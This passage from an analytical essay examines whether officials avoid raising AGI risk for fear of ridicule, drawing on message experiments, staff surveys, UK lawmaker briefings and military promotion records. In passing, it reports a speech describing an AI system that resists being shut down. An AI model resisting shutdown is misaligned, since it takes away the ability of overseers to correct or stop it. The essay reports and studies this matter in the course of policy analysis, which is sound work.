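One study is less encouraging for advocates who want to rouse the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 people in the United States messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random.

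Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the themes, so one had to come last even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act. The study had no control group, so the results can't show whether the extinction messages made anyone less willing to act. Several of the authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, and they sought themes that would mobilise voters. They also collected the data almost a year before the doomsday warnings that alarmed Congress in September 2026.

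Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction performed poorly, none of which involves ridicule. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. In polls they cite, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public ranked AI low on lists of important problems. Many people apparently find the danger credible but care more about other problems. An official who raises it may meet the same response, and it would be a mistake to interpret that as ridicule.

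### Legislators' inboxes

These experiments all tested members of the public, but Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested people in government. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. They then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

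Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the background-only emails, and stories increased it by 34%. The gap between the two is too small to show that either worked better. Both figures are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had responded to the background email, stories would have raised that to 6.7%. Ethical and economic versions did equally well, and offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more.

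So a story doesn't seem to make legislators take a technical subject less seriously. But these stories were about real events, not science fiction. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives as examples the growing competition between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. The emails went to offices, so staff presumably made some of the clicks. Clicking is also easy to do unobserved, and a legislator could follow a link out of curiosity and never mention AI on the floor.

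### Private answers and public ridicule

People who fill in a questionnaire alone have no audience. The deputy secretary might privately rate an AGI catastrophe as quite likely and still laugh at the analyst's page because he expects everyone else in the room to laugh. His private answer would then be no guide to the reception she can expect or the one she fears.

The experiments also asked people about a danger, but not about the person who warned them of it. A listener might become a little more worried about AI while thinking a little less of the analyst who raised it, and only the change in their opinion of the analyst matters for her career.

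A better experiment would randomly assign officials to raise or endorse an AGI scenario before colleagues. To measure the penalty, researchers could give officials a briefing by an unnamed analyst, with the same pages on ransomware and pipelines in every copy. Some copies would have no other pages. Others would add a page describing, in plain language, a company whose AI can do the work of a million programmers. A third version would describe the same scenario using the words "AGI" and "superintelligence", and a fourth would instead add an equally speculative page on a power grid failure. Readers would then rate the pipeline pages and the analyst's judgement. If only the version with the loaded words lowered the ratings, the analyst could avoid the penalty by changing her wording. If both AI versions lowered them but the power grid version did not, the subject itself would carry a stigma.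 If all three added pages lowered them, the readers would be reacting to speculation in general.

Measuring her fear requires a different comparison. Researchers could ask officials to endorse a scenario for a joint briefing and tell a random half that colleagues would see their names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% endorse an AGI scenario anonymously and 25% do so under their names, compared with 70% and 65% for a ransomware scenario. Naming officials lowers endorsement by 15 percentage points for AGI and 5 for ransomware, so the reluctance specific to AGI is 10 points.

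An experiment with four separate groups would need about 2,700 officials to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Asking every official about both scenarios would roughly halve that number but make the experiment's purpose easier to guess. Randomising what officials hear is at least possible. Adam Zelizer, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, described briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature on real bills, with four of 16 topics drawn at random for each member.

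Randomising what officials say is more ethically difficult, since a researcher who believed the stigma was real would be asking some of them to damage their careers. A simulated meeting with an invented agenda would avoid that, but people with nothing at stake may speak more freely than they would at work.

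## Self-report: surveys, interviews and briefings of officials

Experiments on the public can't show what officials privately think, so some researchers and campaigners have asked officials and lawmakers directly. Those who responded said a fair amount about AGI itself but much less about the professional and social risks of discussing it, partly because few people seem to have asked about those risks.

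### Guessing what other people think

An official who expects her colleagues to laugh is guessing at their beliefs, and research on climate change suggests that people often misjudge what others believe. In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, Mildenberger and Tingley (2017) compared what people believed with what they thought others believed, using six surveys of the public in the United States and China and of political and intellectual elites in the United States. Every group tended to underestimate how many people held pro-climate views. They also showed egocentric bias, assuming that others were more like themselves than they really were.

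For worried officials, these two errors partly offset each other. Suppose that 60 of the 100 officials in an office take AGI seriously. Those who do might guess that the number is 50, while those who don't might guess 30. Both guesses are too low, but the worried officials' guess is closer, and they are the only ones with a belief to hide. The average guess across the office may therefore make pluralistic ignorance look like a bigger cause of silence than it is.

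Correcting people's guesses about others' views seems to help. Mildenberger and Tingley found that support for climate policies rose after people updated their estimates of what others thought. They also describe an earlier experiment by Geiger and Swim, in which people who underestimated others' concern about the climate talked about it less because they feared social penalties, but became more willing to discuss it once researchers gave them the real figures. An agency could try this with AGI by polling its staff and publishing the results. It might work less well than it did for climate change, because many officials have probably never formed a view about AGI, and there may be little agreement for a poll to reveal.

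Congressional aides have to guess at voters' opinions as well as colleagues'. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes emailed the chief of staff and legislative director, or the nearest equivalent, in every House and Senate office in August 2016. They asked about gun control, carbon pollution, the repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and the minimum wage. Aides misjudged what their constituents wanted on all five issues, and often thought them more conservative than they were. Yet 80% said constituent opinion was extremely or very important to the advice they gave. Aides were less accurate if their own views differed from their constituents', or if they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and citizens' groups.

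If senior aides misread voters on the minimum wage, they could easily misread them on AGI too. An aide might tell a member that a speech about superintelligence would look ridiculous at home when most voters there would find it reasonable. But the study only measured aides' guesses about voters, and aides may worry more about being laughed at by colleagues. Mildenberger and Tingley also used the same data for congressional staff, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about that group.

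Few aides answered either survey. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues heard from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%, and some offices forbid staff to take part in surveys. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) describes another survey, which drew 525 responses from more than 12,000 staff, or just over 4%.

Suppose 9.6% of the aides invited to take a survey about AGI responded, and 60% of those respondents took AGI seriously. The share among all invited aides could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others did, to 96%, if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues could check that their respondents resembled other senior aides in most observable ways, although 54% worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior aides. An AGI survey couldn't check whether its respondents were as afraid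 to discuss AGI as other aides, because nobody has records of who is afraid. Aides who are afraid also have a particular reason to ignore the survey.

### What officials have said openly

Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, discussed AGI with the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025, after the administration had left office. The interview was titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. In an online discussion of it with the same title, one reader argued that the government clearly didn't know, because it would already have banned or nationalised the work if it took the AI companies' claims seriously. Another thought "the government" was too large and diffuse to know anything so complicated, though some people and teams inside it surely did.

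The first reader infers disbelief from inaction too quickly, since inaction can have many other causes. The second reader's point is a good reason not to treat one adviser's views as those of the officials who worked around him. The fact that Buchanan gave the interview after he had left doesn't mean much either, because former officials speak more freely about almost everything.

Beall says in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that he has talked with members of Congress, industry and two administrations, and that many of them say it is too late to stop the race. Such people would stay silent because they see no point in speaking, rather than because they are sceptical or afraid of ridicule. Beall was paraphrasing private conversations in a speech that called for action, so he may have overstated their fatalism.

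He clearly expects some listeners to think of science fiction. After describing an AI system that resists being shut down, he assures them that this is not a Dan Simmons novel. He also praises a few AI executives for their courage in speaking openly, which implies that doing so is risky. But he doesn't say that he or any colleague at the Pentagon was harmed by it, and he now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, where raising AGI is part of his job.

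In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, academia and civil society met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion. Participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could endanger national security and global stability, but their estimates of when AGI might arrive varied widely. Some argued that the concept of AGI was too incoherent, or AGI itself too distant, to deserve policymakers' sustained attention.

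Participants also blamed the government's unpreparedness on fragmented efforts, a lack of technical capacity, a focus on present-day AI and confusion over what AGI means. Any of these could explain officials' silence instead of stigma. The summary mentions fear of punishment only among AI companies, which might therefore hesitate to report dangerous incidents to the government.

The forum followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This may have encouraged frankness, but Washington also uses the rule for routine subjects, so its use here isn't evidence that AGI is an embarrassing topic. An official who feared for her career might still have kept quiet because the other participants would know what she had said. The organisers named two members of Congress who took part, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Both had already spoken publicly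 about the dangers of AI, so attending revealed little new about their views. The Future of Life Institute funded both the forum and the survey of 111 security practitioners. People who dismiss AGI may have been less willing to spend a day at the forum.

Lawmakers were more open at a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, according to a press account reproduced in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Rep. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time. Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the members he didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to fund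 safety research seriously. The speakers disagreed about the risk, but nobody in the account seems to have laughed at it.

The meeting was quiet mainly because Congress was busy with surveillance powers and a war with Iran. Much of the discussion had nothing to do with AGI. Members asked about energy use, AI-generated pornography and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, approvingly compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek. Crane also raised the most alarming idea as a question to experts, which let him put it on the record without claiming to believe it. A civil servant could do the same in a memo, but would have more trouble finding a panel of experts to ask.

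### How many members of Congress discuss AGI

A rough amateur count used two AI models to assess all 535 members of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for each member's public statements on AI, and GPT-4o scored how seriously each member took AGI. Roughly 20 members, or about 4%, scored highly. The search found no substantial statement about AI from another 151.

Taking AGI seriously had no obvious link to ideology, although the members most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats. About a third of the 20 or so members were concerned only or mainly with losing a race to China. A member can therefore discuss AGI as a matter of great-power competition, which is a respectable topic, without mentioning loss of control.

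The count includes some weak cases. Rep. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, is included for comparing winning in AI to the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency, which isn't really about AGI. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but acknowledged that the scores were noisy. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the count is a poor guide to Congress after the alarm of September 2026.

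Two of the quotations bear on the giggle factor. Senator Bernie Sanders said the science-fiction fear of AI running the world was less outrageous than people may have thought, and Senator Richard Blumenthal insisted that the future was not science fiction. Both seem to have expected the science-fiction objection and answered it in advance. They spoke anyway, though, and both are senior politicians with no supervisor to appraise them.

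If 50 members were hiding a fear of AGI, the count would look exactly the same as if none were.

### Briefings in the British parliaments

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, asks lawmakers to sign a public statement, which is more revealing than asking for their opinion. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work in Britain, has published two accounts of it.

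The earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), covers late 2024 to mid-May 2025. García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, in roughly equal shares, and one in three signed the statement. Her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, runs to February 2026. By then there had been 140 introductory briefings, 126 with lawmakers and 14 with staff alone, and more than 100 lawmakers supported the statement.

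The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies want to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. When ControlAI first showed the text to some staff and members of Parliament (MPs), they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

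They were wrong. People who worked in Parliament every day overestimated how much a frightening word would put their colleagues off, much as congressional aides misjudged voters. But the wording also made signing easier. A lawmaker who signs agrees that eminent people have warned of extinction, which is plainly true, and doesn't have to say that she expects it herself. Her own claim, about national and global security, is milder. So the signatures are good evidence that lawmakers will sign a statement that mentions extinction when it attributes the warning to eminent people, and weaker evidence that they would raise the idea on their own.

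García Martínez recorded plenty of reluctance, but little of it sounds like fear. She estimated that 80–85% of the lawmakers she met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, often from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer told her it was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Some lawmakers suspected that company bosses were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment. One thought a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others were defeatist and asked how anyone could control such a technology when governments couldn't even keep videos of suicides off the internet. Another lawmaker interrupted her to ask what they were supposed to do about the problem.

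There are a few hints of embarrassment. Lawmakers and staff liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions", although that suggests embarrassment about not understanding AI rather than about taking it seriously. García Martínez once took notes so frantically that a parliamentarian grew uneasy, perhaps because the remark wasn't for wider circulation. She also writes that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to recruit because they saw more risk in taking a stance. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce colleagues and the campaign started to spread by itself.

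This is close to what Kuran's theory predicts if lawmakers differ in how many others must speak before they will. Later figures also fit the theory. According to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, there were 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If 70 early briefings produced 23 signatures and 160 meetings produced 78, then the later 90 produced 55, a success rate of about 60% and nearly double the early rate. Almost 50 signatories would have signed without a meeting. These estimates are rough, since some people briefed early may have signed late.

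The success rate may have improved for reasons other than a falling risk of looking foolish. Supporters presumably introduced the colleagues they thought most likely to agree, and García Martínez had more practice. Constituents sent emails, AI systems became visibly more capable, and a scandal over sexualised deepfakes made lawmakers doubt that existing law was adequate.

One crude test of career risk is to compare lawmakers who have more to lose with those who have less. Most members of the House of Lords sit for life and answer to no voters. The figures from February and May 2026 give roughly eight signatures for every ten briefings among MPs, nine among peers and ten in the devolved legislatures. MPs have the lowest ratio, as one might expect of people who hope to become ministers. But the gaps are small, the totals include people who signed without a briefing, and members of the devolved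 legislatures also have to win elections. If career risk strongly deterred lawmakers from signing, peers would probably stand out more.

Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report that considers superintelligence as a possible cause of such an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. Both have sat in the Commons since 1997 and probably no longer expect ministerial office, so their support doesn't show that an ambitious newcomer would feel as free to back it.

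ControlAI has an incentive to present its campaign as a success. García Martínez works for it, and lgonza and the co-author, who recommend that donors give it more money, disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. A public list of names is hard to fake, so the total is more trustworthy than the descriptions of how meetings felt. The success rate is easier to misread because it covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and someone who finds the subject ridiculous can delete the invitation. The 93 signatories at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. These accounts don't show how many of the other 93% disagreed, were busy, never saw the email or were afraid.

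### Congressional staff in 2023

In a similar effort in Washington, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. The researcher, who writes as Orpheus, described them in a published conversation, Orpheus and hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Before the meetings, Orpheus feared the giggle factor and wondered whether staff would laugh and say that extinction sounded like science fiction.

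Most staff were busy, knew little about AI and were glad to have someone answer basic questions. Some volunteered that they were worried about AI systems like Skynet in *The Terminator*, and were pleased that other people were working on it. They used the film as a convenient way to describe a concern they already had.

This openness led to very little action. Many staff seemed concerned about extinction but had no plans to work on it and didn't expect their member to. About 10% of offices were keen to introduce or help shape AI legislation. Orpheus counted only about four staffers who cared deeply about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. The concerned staff had told a visitor they were worried, so an inability to say so can't explain their inaction. Simpler explanations are that they lacked time and believed the job was someone else's. They may still have feared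 raising the subject with their own boss, which is riskier than agreeing with a guest.

Orpheus warned that staff are supposed to be kind and wouldn't tell a visitor that a meeting had wasted their time. García Martínez made the same point about Parliament. Both therefore gave more weight to actions, such as an introduction to a colleague. Orpheus did modestly well by that measure. Some staff shared work their offices were drafting, and a few introductions led to two members of Congress.

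The meetings also tested staff reactions only mildly. Orpheus usually included loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of dangers and seldom emphasised them, a caution it later regretted. Staff who were receptive to talk of "global security risks" might have reacted differently to a full account of an AI takeover.

The conversation's clearest evidence of reputational fear concerns advocates, not officials. One fairly prominent person in AI governance told Orpheus not to hold the meetings. Orpheus found that the culture among AI policy advocates in Washington discouraged them from saying plainly what they believed, and thought some really would lose "seriousness points" if they did. If advocates softened their message because they expected officials to laugh, officials heard fewer blunt warnings and may have concluded that serious people didn't hold such views. Officials could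 then have become reluctant to speak up themselves, even if none of them had ever mocked anyone.

### Getting people to admit to fear

None of these briefings was designed to find out whether fear had kept officials quiet. Asking them directly would be better, and researchers have asked university faculty similar questions about unidentified aerial phenomena. But the answers could mislead in either direction. An official who withheld a warning to protect her career may say she was too busy, because admitting the real reason would make her look cowardly. And now that senators discuss AI catastrophe openly, an official who never thought about it may prefer to remember that she was worried all along but didn't dare say so.

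Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues reduced the first problem by using a list experiment to estimate how many aides had changed their minds about legislation after an interest group gave money to their member. Few would admit this if asked outright. In a list experiment, researchers show half the respondents a list of ordinary statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements apply to them, so nobody can tell which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share to whom the sensitive statement applies. In this study it was about 45%, which is high for something so discreditable.

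The same method would work for a survey about AGI. The sensitive statement could be "I have left a concern about advanced AI out of my work because of how it would reflect on me." If officials who saw the short list counted an average of 2.1 statements and those who saw the long list counted 2.3, about 20% would have left out a concern for this reason. The method protects officials who know their motives but would rather not disclose them, though it can't correct for those who have forgotten or misread their motives.

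But the method needs a lot of people. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, two groups of 50 give a margin of error of nearly 40 percentage points either way, so even the 45% figure for campaign money is imprecise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 20%, researchers would need about 780 officials. At a response rate of 9.6%, they would have to invite more than 8,000. Congress has only about 1,000 chiefs of staff and legislative directors, so the researchers would have to include junior staff or go to the executive branch. An agency's leaders there could make participation much easier by approving the survey, or much harder by questioning its purpose.

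## Promotion records: what happens to officers who back unpopular ideas

Surveys can at best record what officials fear will happen to them, while promotion records could show whether it happens. The US armed forces are well suited to this comparison because officers of similar seniority come up for promotion together under the same rules. But nobody seems to have compared officers who raised AGI scenarios with their peers, and there may be too few such officers to do so. The available evidence is mostly a handful of famous careers and some statistics on officers in general.

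### How an officer gets promoted

Promotion boards, made up of senior officers, rely mainly on supervisors' regular evaluation reports, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management* explains that for promotion to captain and above, the board ranks all the officers who meet the standard and recommends them from the top of the list until the places run out.

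Congress expected good officers to miss out. When it passed the governing law in 1980, a House committee wrote that a working system would necessarily pass over some fully qualified people, and published these expectations:

| Promotion | Officers promoted | Entrants who get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Captain to major | 80% | 65% |
| Major to lieutenant colonel | 70% | 41% |
| Lieutenant colonel to colonel | 50% | 18% |
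| Colonel to brigadier general | no figure | 1.6% |

The last column does not account for resignations and voluntary retirements, so the real shares may be lower. Lieutenants, captains and majors who miss promotion twice normally have to leave, a rule known as "up or out". The main exceptions are officers close to a pension and those their service chooses to keep. Lieutenant colonels can generally stay until they have served 28 years, and colonels until they have served 30.

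A board that has to turn away half of a competent group needs reasons to prefer one officer to another but has little time to find them. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Promotion Board Process* describes a board on which a member had about 20 minutes to study each candidate's file and usually a minute or less to present it before the others voted. If nine of an officer's ten reports are glowing and one is merely good, the good one may be what the members remember.

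A performance report can damage an officer's career even when its wording is positive. Government Executive's *What 'Promotable' Really Means* (2007) reports that Cmdr. Mark Russell accused the Navy of trying to push him out for criticising the military's mental health care. His rating had dropped from "early promote" to "promotable". A Navy spokesman said Russell could still become a captain, but a former Navy public affairs officer called his two "promotable" ratings a "kiss of death".

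Officers who back unpopular ideas will usually struggle to prove that anyone punished them for it. GAO found that Army supervisors can give the top rating to no more than half of the officers they evaluate in each grade, counted over the supervisor's whole career. A supervisor may therefore give a strong officer an average rating to save a top one for somebody else. A major who wrote a paper about AGI and then received an average rating couldn't tell whether her supervisor disliked the paper, was short of top ratings or thought her work was average.

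A modest penalty at each promotion board adds up over a career. At the rates Congress expected, a captain has a 28% chance of getting through three boards to become a colonel (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). If backing an unpopular idea lowers the chance at each board by ten percentage points, that falls to about 17%. A penalty of this size would still be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the colonels' board alone, a researcher would need about 390 officers who had backed an unpopular idea and as many similar officers who hadn't.

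Career civil servants don't face up-or-out rules. An analyst with a mediocre appraisal can stay in her grade for decades or apply to another agency. At the time of GAO's review, federal policy also barred agencies from limiting how many civilians could get a given rating, as the Army does with officers. Officers have fewer alternatives because the armed forces fill nearly all their senior ranks from within. Political appointees don't face promotion boards. Most expect to leave with the president, and their next job depends more on patrons, firms and think tanks than on any appraisal.

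### Civilians or admirals

Political scientists disagree about how armed forces come to accept new ideas. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* contrasts the two best-known answers. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, argues that change mostly comes from civilian leaders, who force it on a reluctant service in response to foreign threats. Civilians seldom know enough about warfare to design the change themselves, so they get ideas from mavericks, officers who openly promote something their organisation rejects and therefore need a powerful civilian ally.

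In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen gives civilians a much smaller role. He thinks innovation comes from competition within a service, and succeeds when respected senior officers create a new path to senior rank for officers who practise the new way of war. Without that path, those officers end up in what USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's New Ways of War* (2014) calls "a dead-end speciality" that doesn't qualify them to become admirals. On this view, a maverick who attacks the service from outside its hierarchy may achieve less than a conventional admiral who changes the requirements for promotion.

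Naval aviation is one of Rosen's main cases. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, became the first chief of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921. He presented aircraft as an aid to the fleet and kept aviators in the Navy's ordinary chain of command, where they could still hope to become admirals. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers and naval air stations for officers with aviation qualifications, which gave ambitious officers a reason to earn them. Ernest King, who led the Navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot in 1927, at 48.

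Billy Mitchell, the assistant chief of the Army Air Service, also believed in aircraft but used very different tactics. His bombers sank a captured German battleship in a 1921 test, and he campaigned in the press for an independent air force. In 1925, after a Navy airship crashed, he publicly accused the leaders of the Army and Navy of criminal negligence and something close to treason. A court-martial convicted him and suspended him for five years, and he resigned in 1926.

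The contrast fits Rosen's argument but isn't a clean test of it. The Army tried Mitchell for what he had said about his superiors, which would probably have got him into trouble whatever he thought of aircraft. It sent his ally Henry Arnold, who had testified for him and kept lobbying, to a cavalry post in Kansas, but Arnold went on to command the Army's air forces in the Second World War. Moffett also needed civilians, since Congress passed the 1926 law.

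### Rickover, McMaster and Boyd

Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, is a better example for Posen's argument. Boards passed him over for rear admiral in 1951 and 1952, and he would soon have had to retire. But he had admirers in Congress, and senators held up the promotions of other captains until the Navy gave way. In 1953 it told a new board to choose an officer with experience in nuclear propulsion, and the board chose Rickover. He stayed on active duty until 1982 and had great influence over who served in nuclear submarines, so he also opened the kind of career path Rosen describes.

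But the Navy was already building its first nuclear submarine when the boards rejected him, so they can hardly have rejected the idea itself. He was an engineer competing for one of very few places, and he was famously rude.

Under the statutes summarised in RAND's *Promotion Boards*, service secretaries give promotion boards guidelines that include which skills the service needs. A secretary who wanted more generals who understood advanced AI could list that skill in the guidelines.

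H. R. McMaster had written a book criticising the generals who failed to challenge President Johnson over Vietnam, and in 2005 he led a widely praised counter-insurgency campaign in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar. Promotion boards passed him over for brigadier general in 2006 and 2007. The Army brought General David Petraeus back from Iraq to chair the next board, which selected McMaster. This is roughly what Rosen would predict, because Petraeus was the Army's leading advocate of counter-insurgency. But the president had already adopted that approach in Iraq, so the idea was no longer very unpopular.

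John Boyd developed a mathematical way to compare how well fighter aircraft manoeuvre, fought his Air Force superiors over the design of new ones, and retired as a colonel in 1975. Most colonels retire at that rank, though Boyd's admirers often present him as a brilliant officer whom the Air Force wasted. On the 1980 expectations, only about nine in every 100 officers who reach colonel become generals, and Boyd had already risen further than four-fifths of entrants could expect to. Those figures postdate his career, so they are only a rough guide. His ideas did well anyway, partly because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger backed the lightweight fighter that became the F-16. Boyd's career suggests that a civilian ally can help an officer's idea succeed without doing much for the officer.

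Civilian leaders can also end officers' careers. NPR's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (March 2026) reported that Pete Hegseth had blocked at least six promotions. One anonymous official told NPR that Hegseth was removing senior officers "deemed ideologically incompatible". The Pentagon called the reporting "fake news" and said promotions went to those who had earned them.

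Coercing a promotion board is illegal, but boards only make recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the president or defence secretary must now notify Congress after removing a name from a board's report for any reason other than misconduct. The reported disputes don't involve AI, but an officer who relies on a civilian patron to protect an unpopular view of AGI could lose that protection when the patron leaves.

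### Clever officers and early promotion

Statistics on large numbers of officers avoid the problem of relying on famous names. *Intellectual Capital* (Spain, Mohundro and Banks, 2015) describes a study of 13 years of graduates from West Point, the Army's academy. It used college admission tests, which Spain, Mohundro and Banks consider a good proxy for cognitive ability. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher had 29% lower odds of early promotion to major, 18% lower odds of early promotion to lieutenant colonel and 32% lower odds of selection to command a battalion. Spain, Mohundro and Banks had expected higher cognitive ability to predict success.

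The chance of promotion falls by a smaller percentage than the odds do. If 10% of the lower scorers became majors early, 29% lower odds would mean that about 7% of the higher scorers did. If 40% of the lower scorers got command of a battalion, about 31% of the higher scorers would.

The boards had no direct information about cognitive ability, so they can't have marked anyone down for a test score. Spain and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

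- Clever officers spend more time at university and in unusual assignments, so they collect fewer evaluation reports and less tactical experience.
- Some supervisors are biased against intellect, or take a junior officer's questions for disloyalty.
- Clever officers sense that the Army doesn't value ideas and stop trying as hard.
- They really are worse junior officers.

Only the second possibility would suggest that officers are penalized for voicing awkward ideas. Another possibility is that the officers with higher test scores had worked less hard, since the study compared officers with similar academic records at West Point. The result held for cadets with low, medium and high military grades, which the study used as a measure of motivation. This weakens the effort explanation somewhat, but those grades mostly reflect how well cadets did in their assigned jobs, not how hard they studied.

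Plenty of clever officers have conventional opinions, so two other findings that Spain and colleagues mention are more relevant to AGI. Students at the Army War College scored lower on the personality trait of openness than the general public, and officers selected to command brigades scored lower still. If that is typical, a major with an unusual idea will often have to explain it to a superior who is less curious than most people. From 2011 to 2013, officers with doctorates were also promoted to colonel at a lower rate than the Army average. An officer who leaves her unit for several years to earn a doctorate in AI may therefore slow her career even if she never mentions AGI.

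Douglas Macgregor, an officer with a reputation as a gifted tactician, argued that evaluation reports measured how well officers got along with their superiors and that senior officers punished candid criticism, according to Small Wars Journal's *Loss of Confidence*. His experience may have given him good reason to think so, but it doesn't show how often officers are punished for candor.

### The mavericks nobody remembers

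People remember Mitchell, Rickover and Boyd largely because later events seemed to support them, so famous careers are a biased sample. Suppose that 100 officers back unpopular ideas, ten of them are right, and boards pass over half of each group. Historians might write books about the five passed-over officers who were right and ignore the 45 who were wrong. Their readers would conclude that boards punish foresight, even though the boards in this example passed over both groups at the same rate.

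Historians may also overlook officers who were right and were promoted as usual, because their careers make dull stories. To measure the penalty properly, researchers would have to choose ideas without regard to how they turned out, perhaps by collecting every dissenting article in a service journal from a given year, and then compare the careers of the officers who wrote them with those of similar officers.

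An officer can also be right about one idea and wrong about another. Moffett championed large airships as well as aircraft carriers. In 1933 he and 72 other people died when the airship *Akron* crashed, and the Navy soon gave up on large airships. If he had staked his whole career on them, few people would now cite him as a model innovator. A promotion board in 2026 has no reliable way of knowing whether an officer who warns about AGI is right, as Moffett was about carriers, or wrong, as he was about airships.

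### A career in AI

The US Army created a career field for officers who specialise in AI, known as 49B, on 31 October 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). The Army took applications from serving officers between 5 January and 6 February 2026. Those it selected were due to transfer by 1 October and would then need up to another year to complete the transition.

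Under Rosen's theory, the test is whether these officers become colonels and generals, and it is too early to know. They could end up in a respected technical specialty with few routes to command. The Army could reduce that risk by reserving senior posts for them, as Congress did for naval aviators. The government could go further and create a separate service for them, as it did with the Space Force.

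The field seems to reward the adoption of current tools. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) promises graduate-level training and experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. The uses it lists for the officers' skills are faster battlefield decisions, better logistics and support for robots. It doesn't mention AGI, loss of control or a rival with superintelligence. A 49B officer who improves a supply system has an achievement for her evaluation report. If she instead spends months on a scenario in which AI escapes human control, her supervisor may see it as a distraction, or even as criticism of the systems her unit exists to deliver.

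This also shows a limit of Rosen's theory. Naval aviators could practise flying from carriers, improve and show results in exercises. An AGI scenario is partly a warning about something that hasn't happened, so officers can't practise it in the same way, although they could rehearse a response in a wargame.

A new test for officers seeking their first star might eventually provide an opening for AGI scenarios. Navy Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) reports that colonels and Navy captains will face simulated military problems between February and June 2027, in some versions against an AI-powered adversary. A test could ask them to respond to a rival that suddenly gains a million capable programmers, but the reported plans don't mention such a scenario. The Pentagon hasn't decided how much the results will count, and the adviser leading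 the effort said existing performance reports would remain the "bedrock" of promotion decisions. Officers also take the test only after earlier promotion boards have removed many of those who started out with them.

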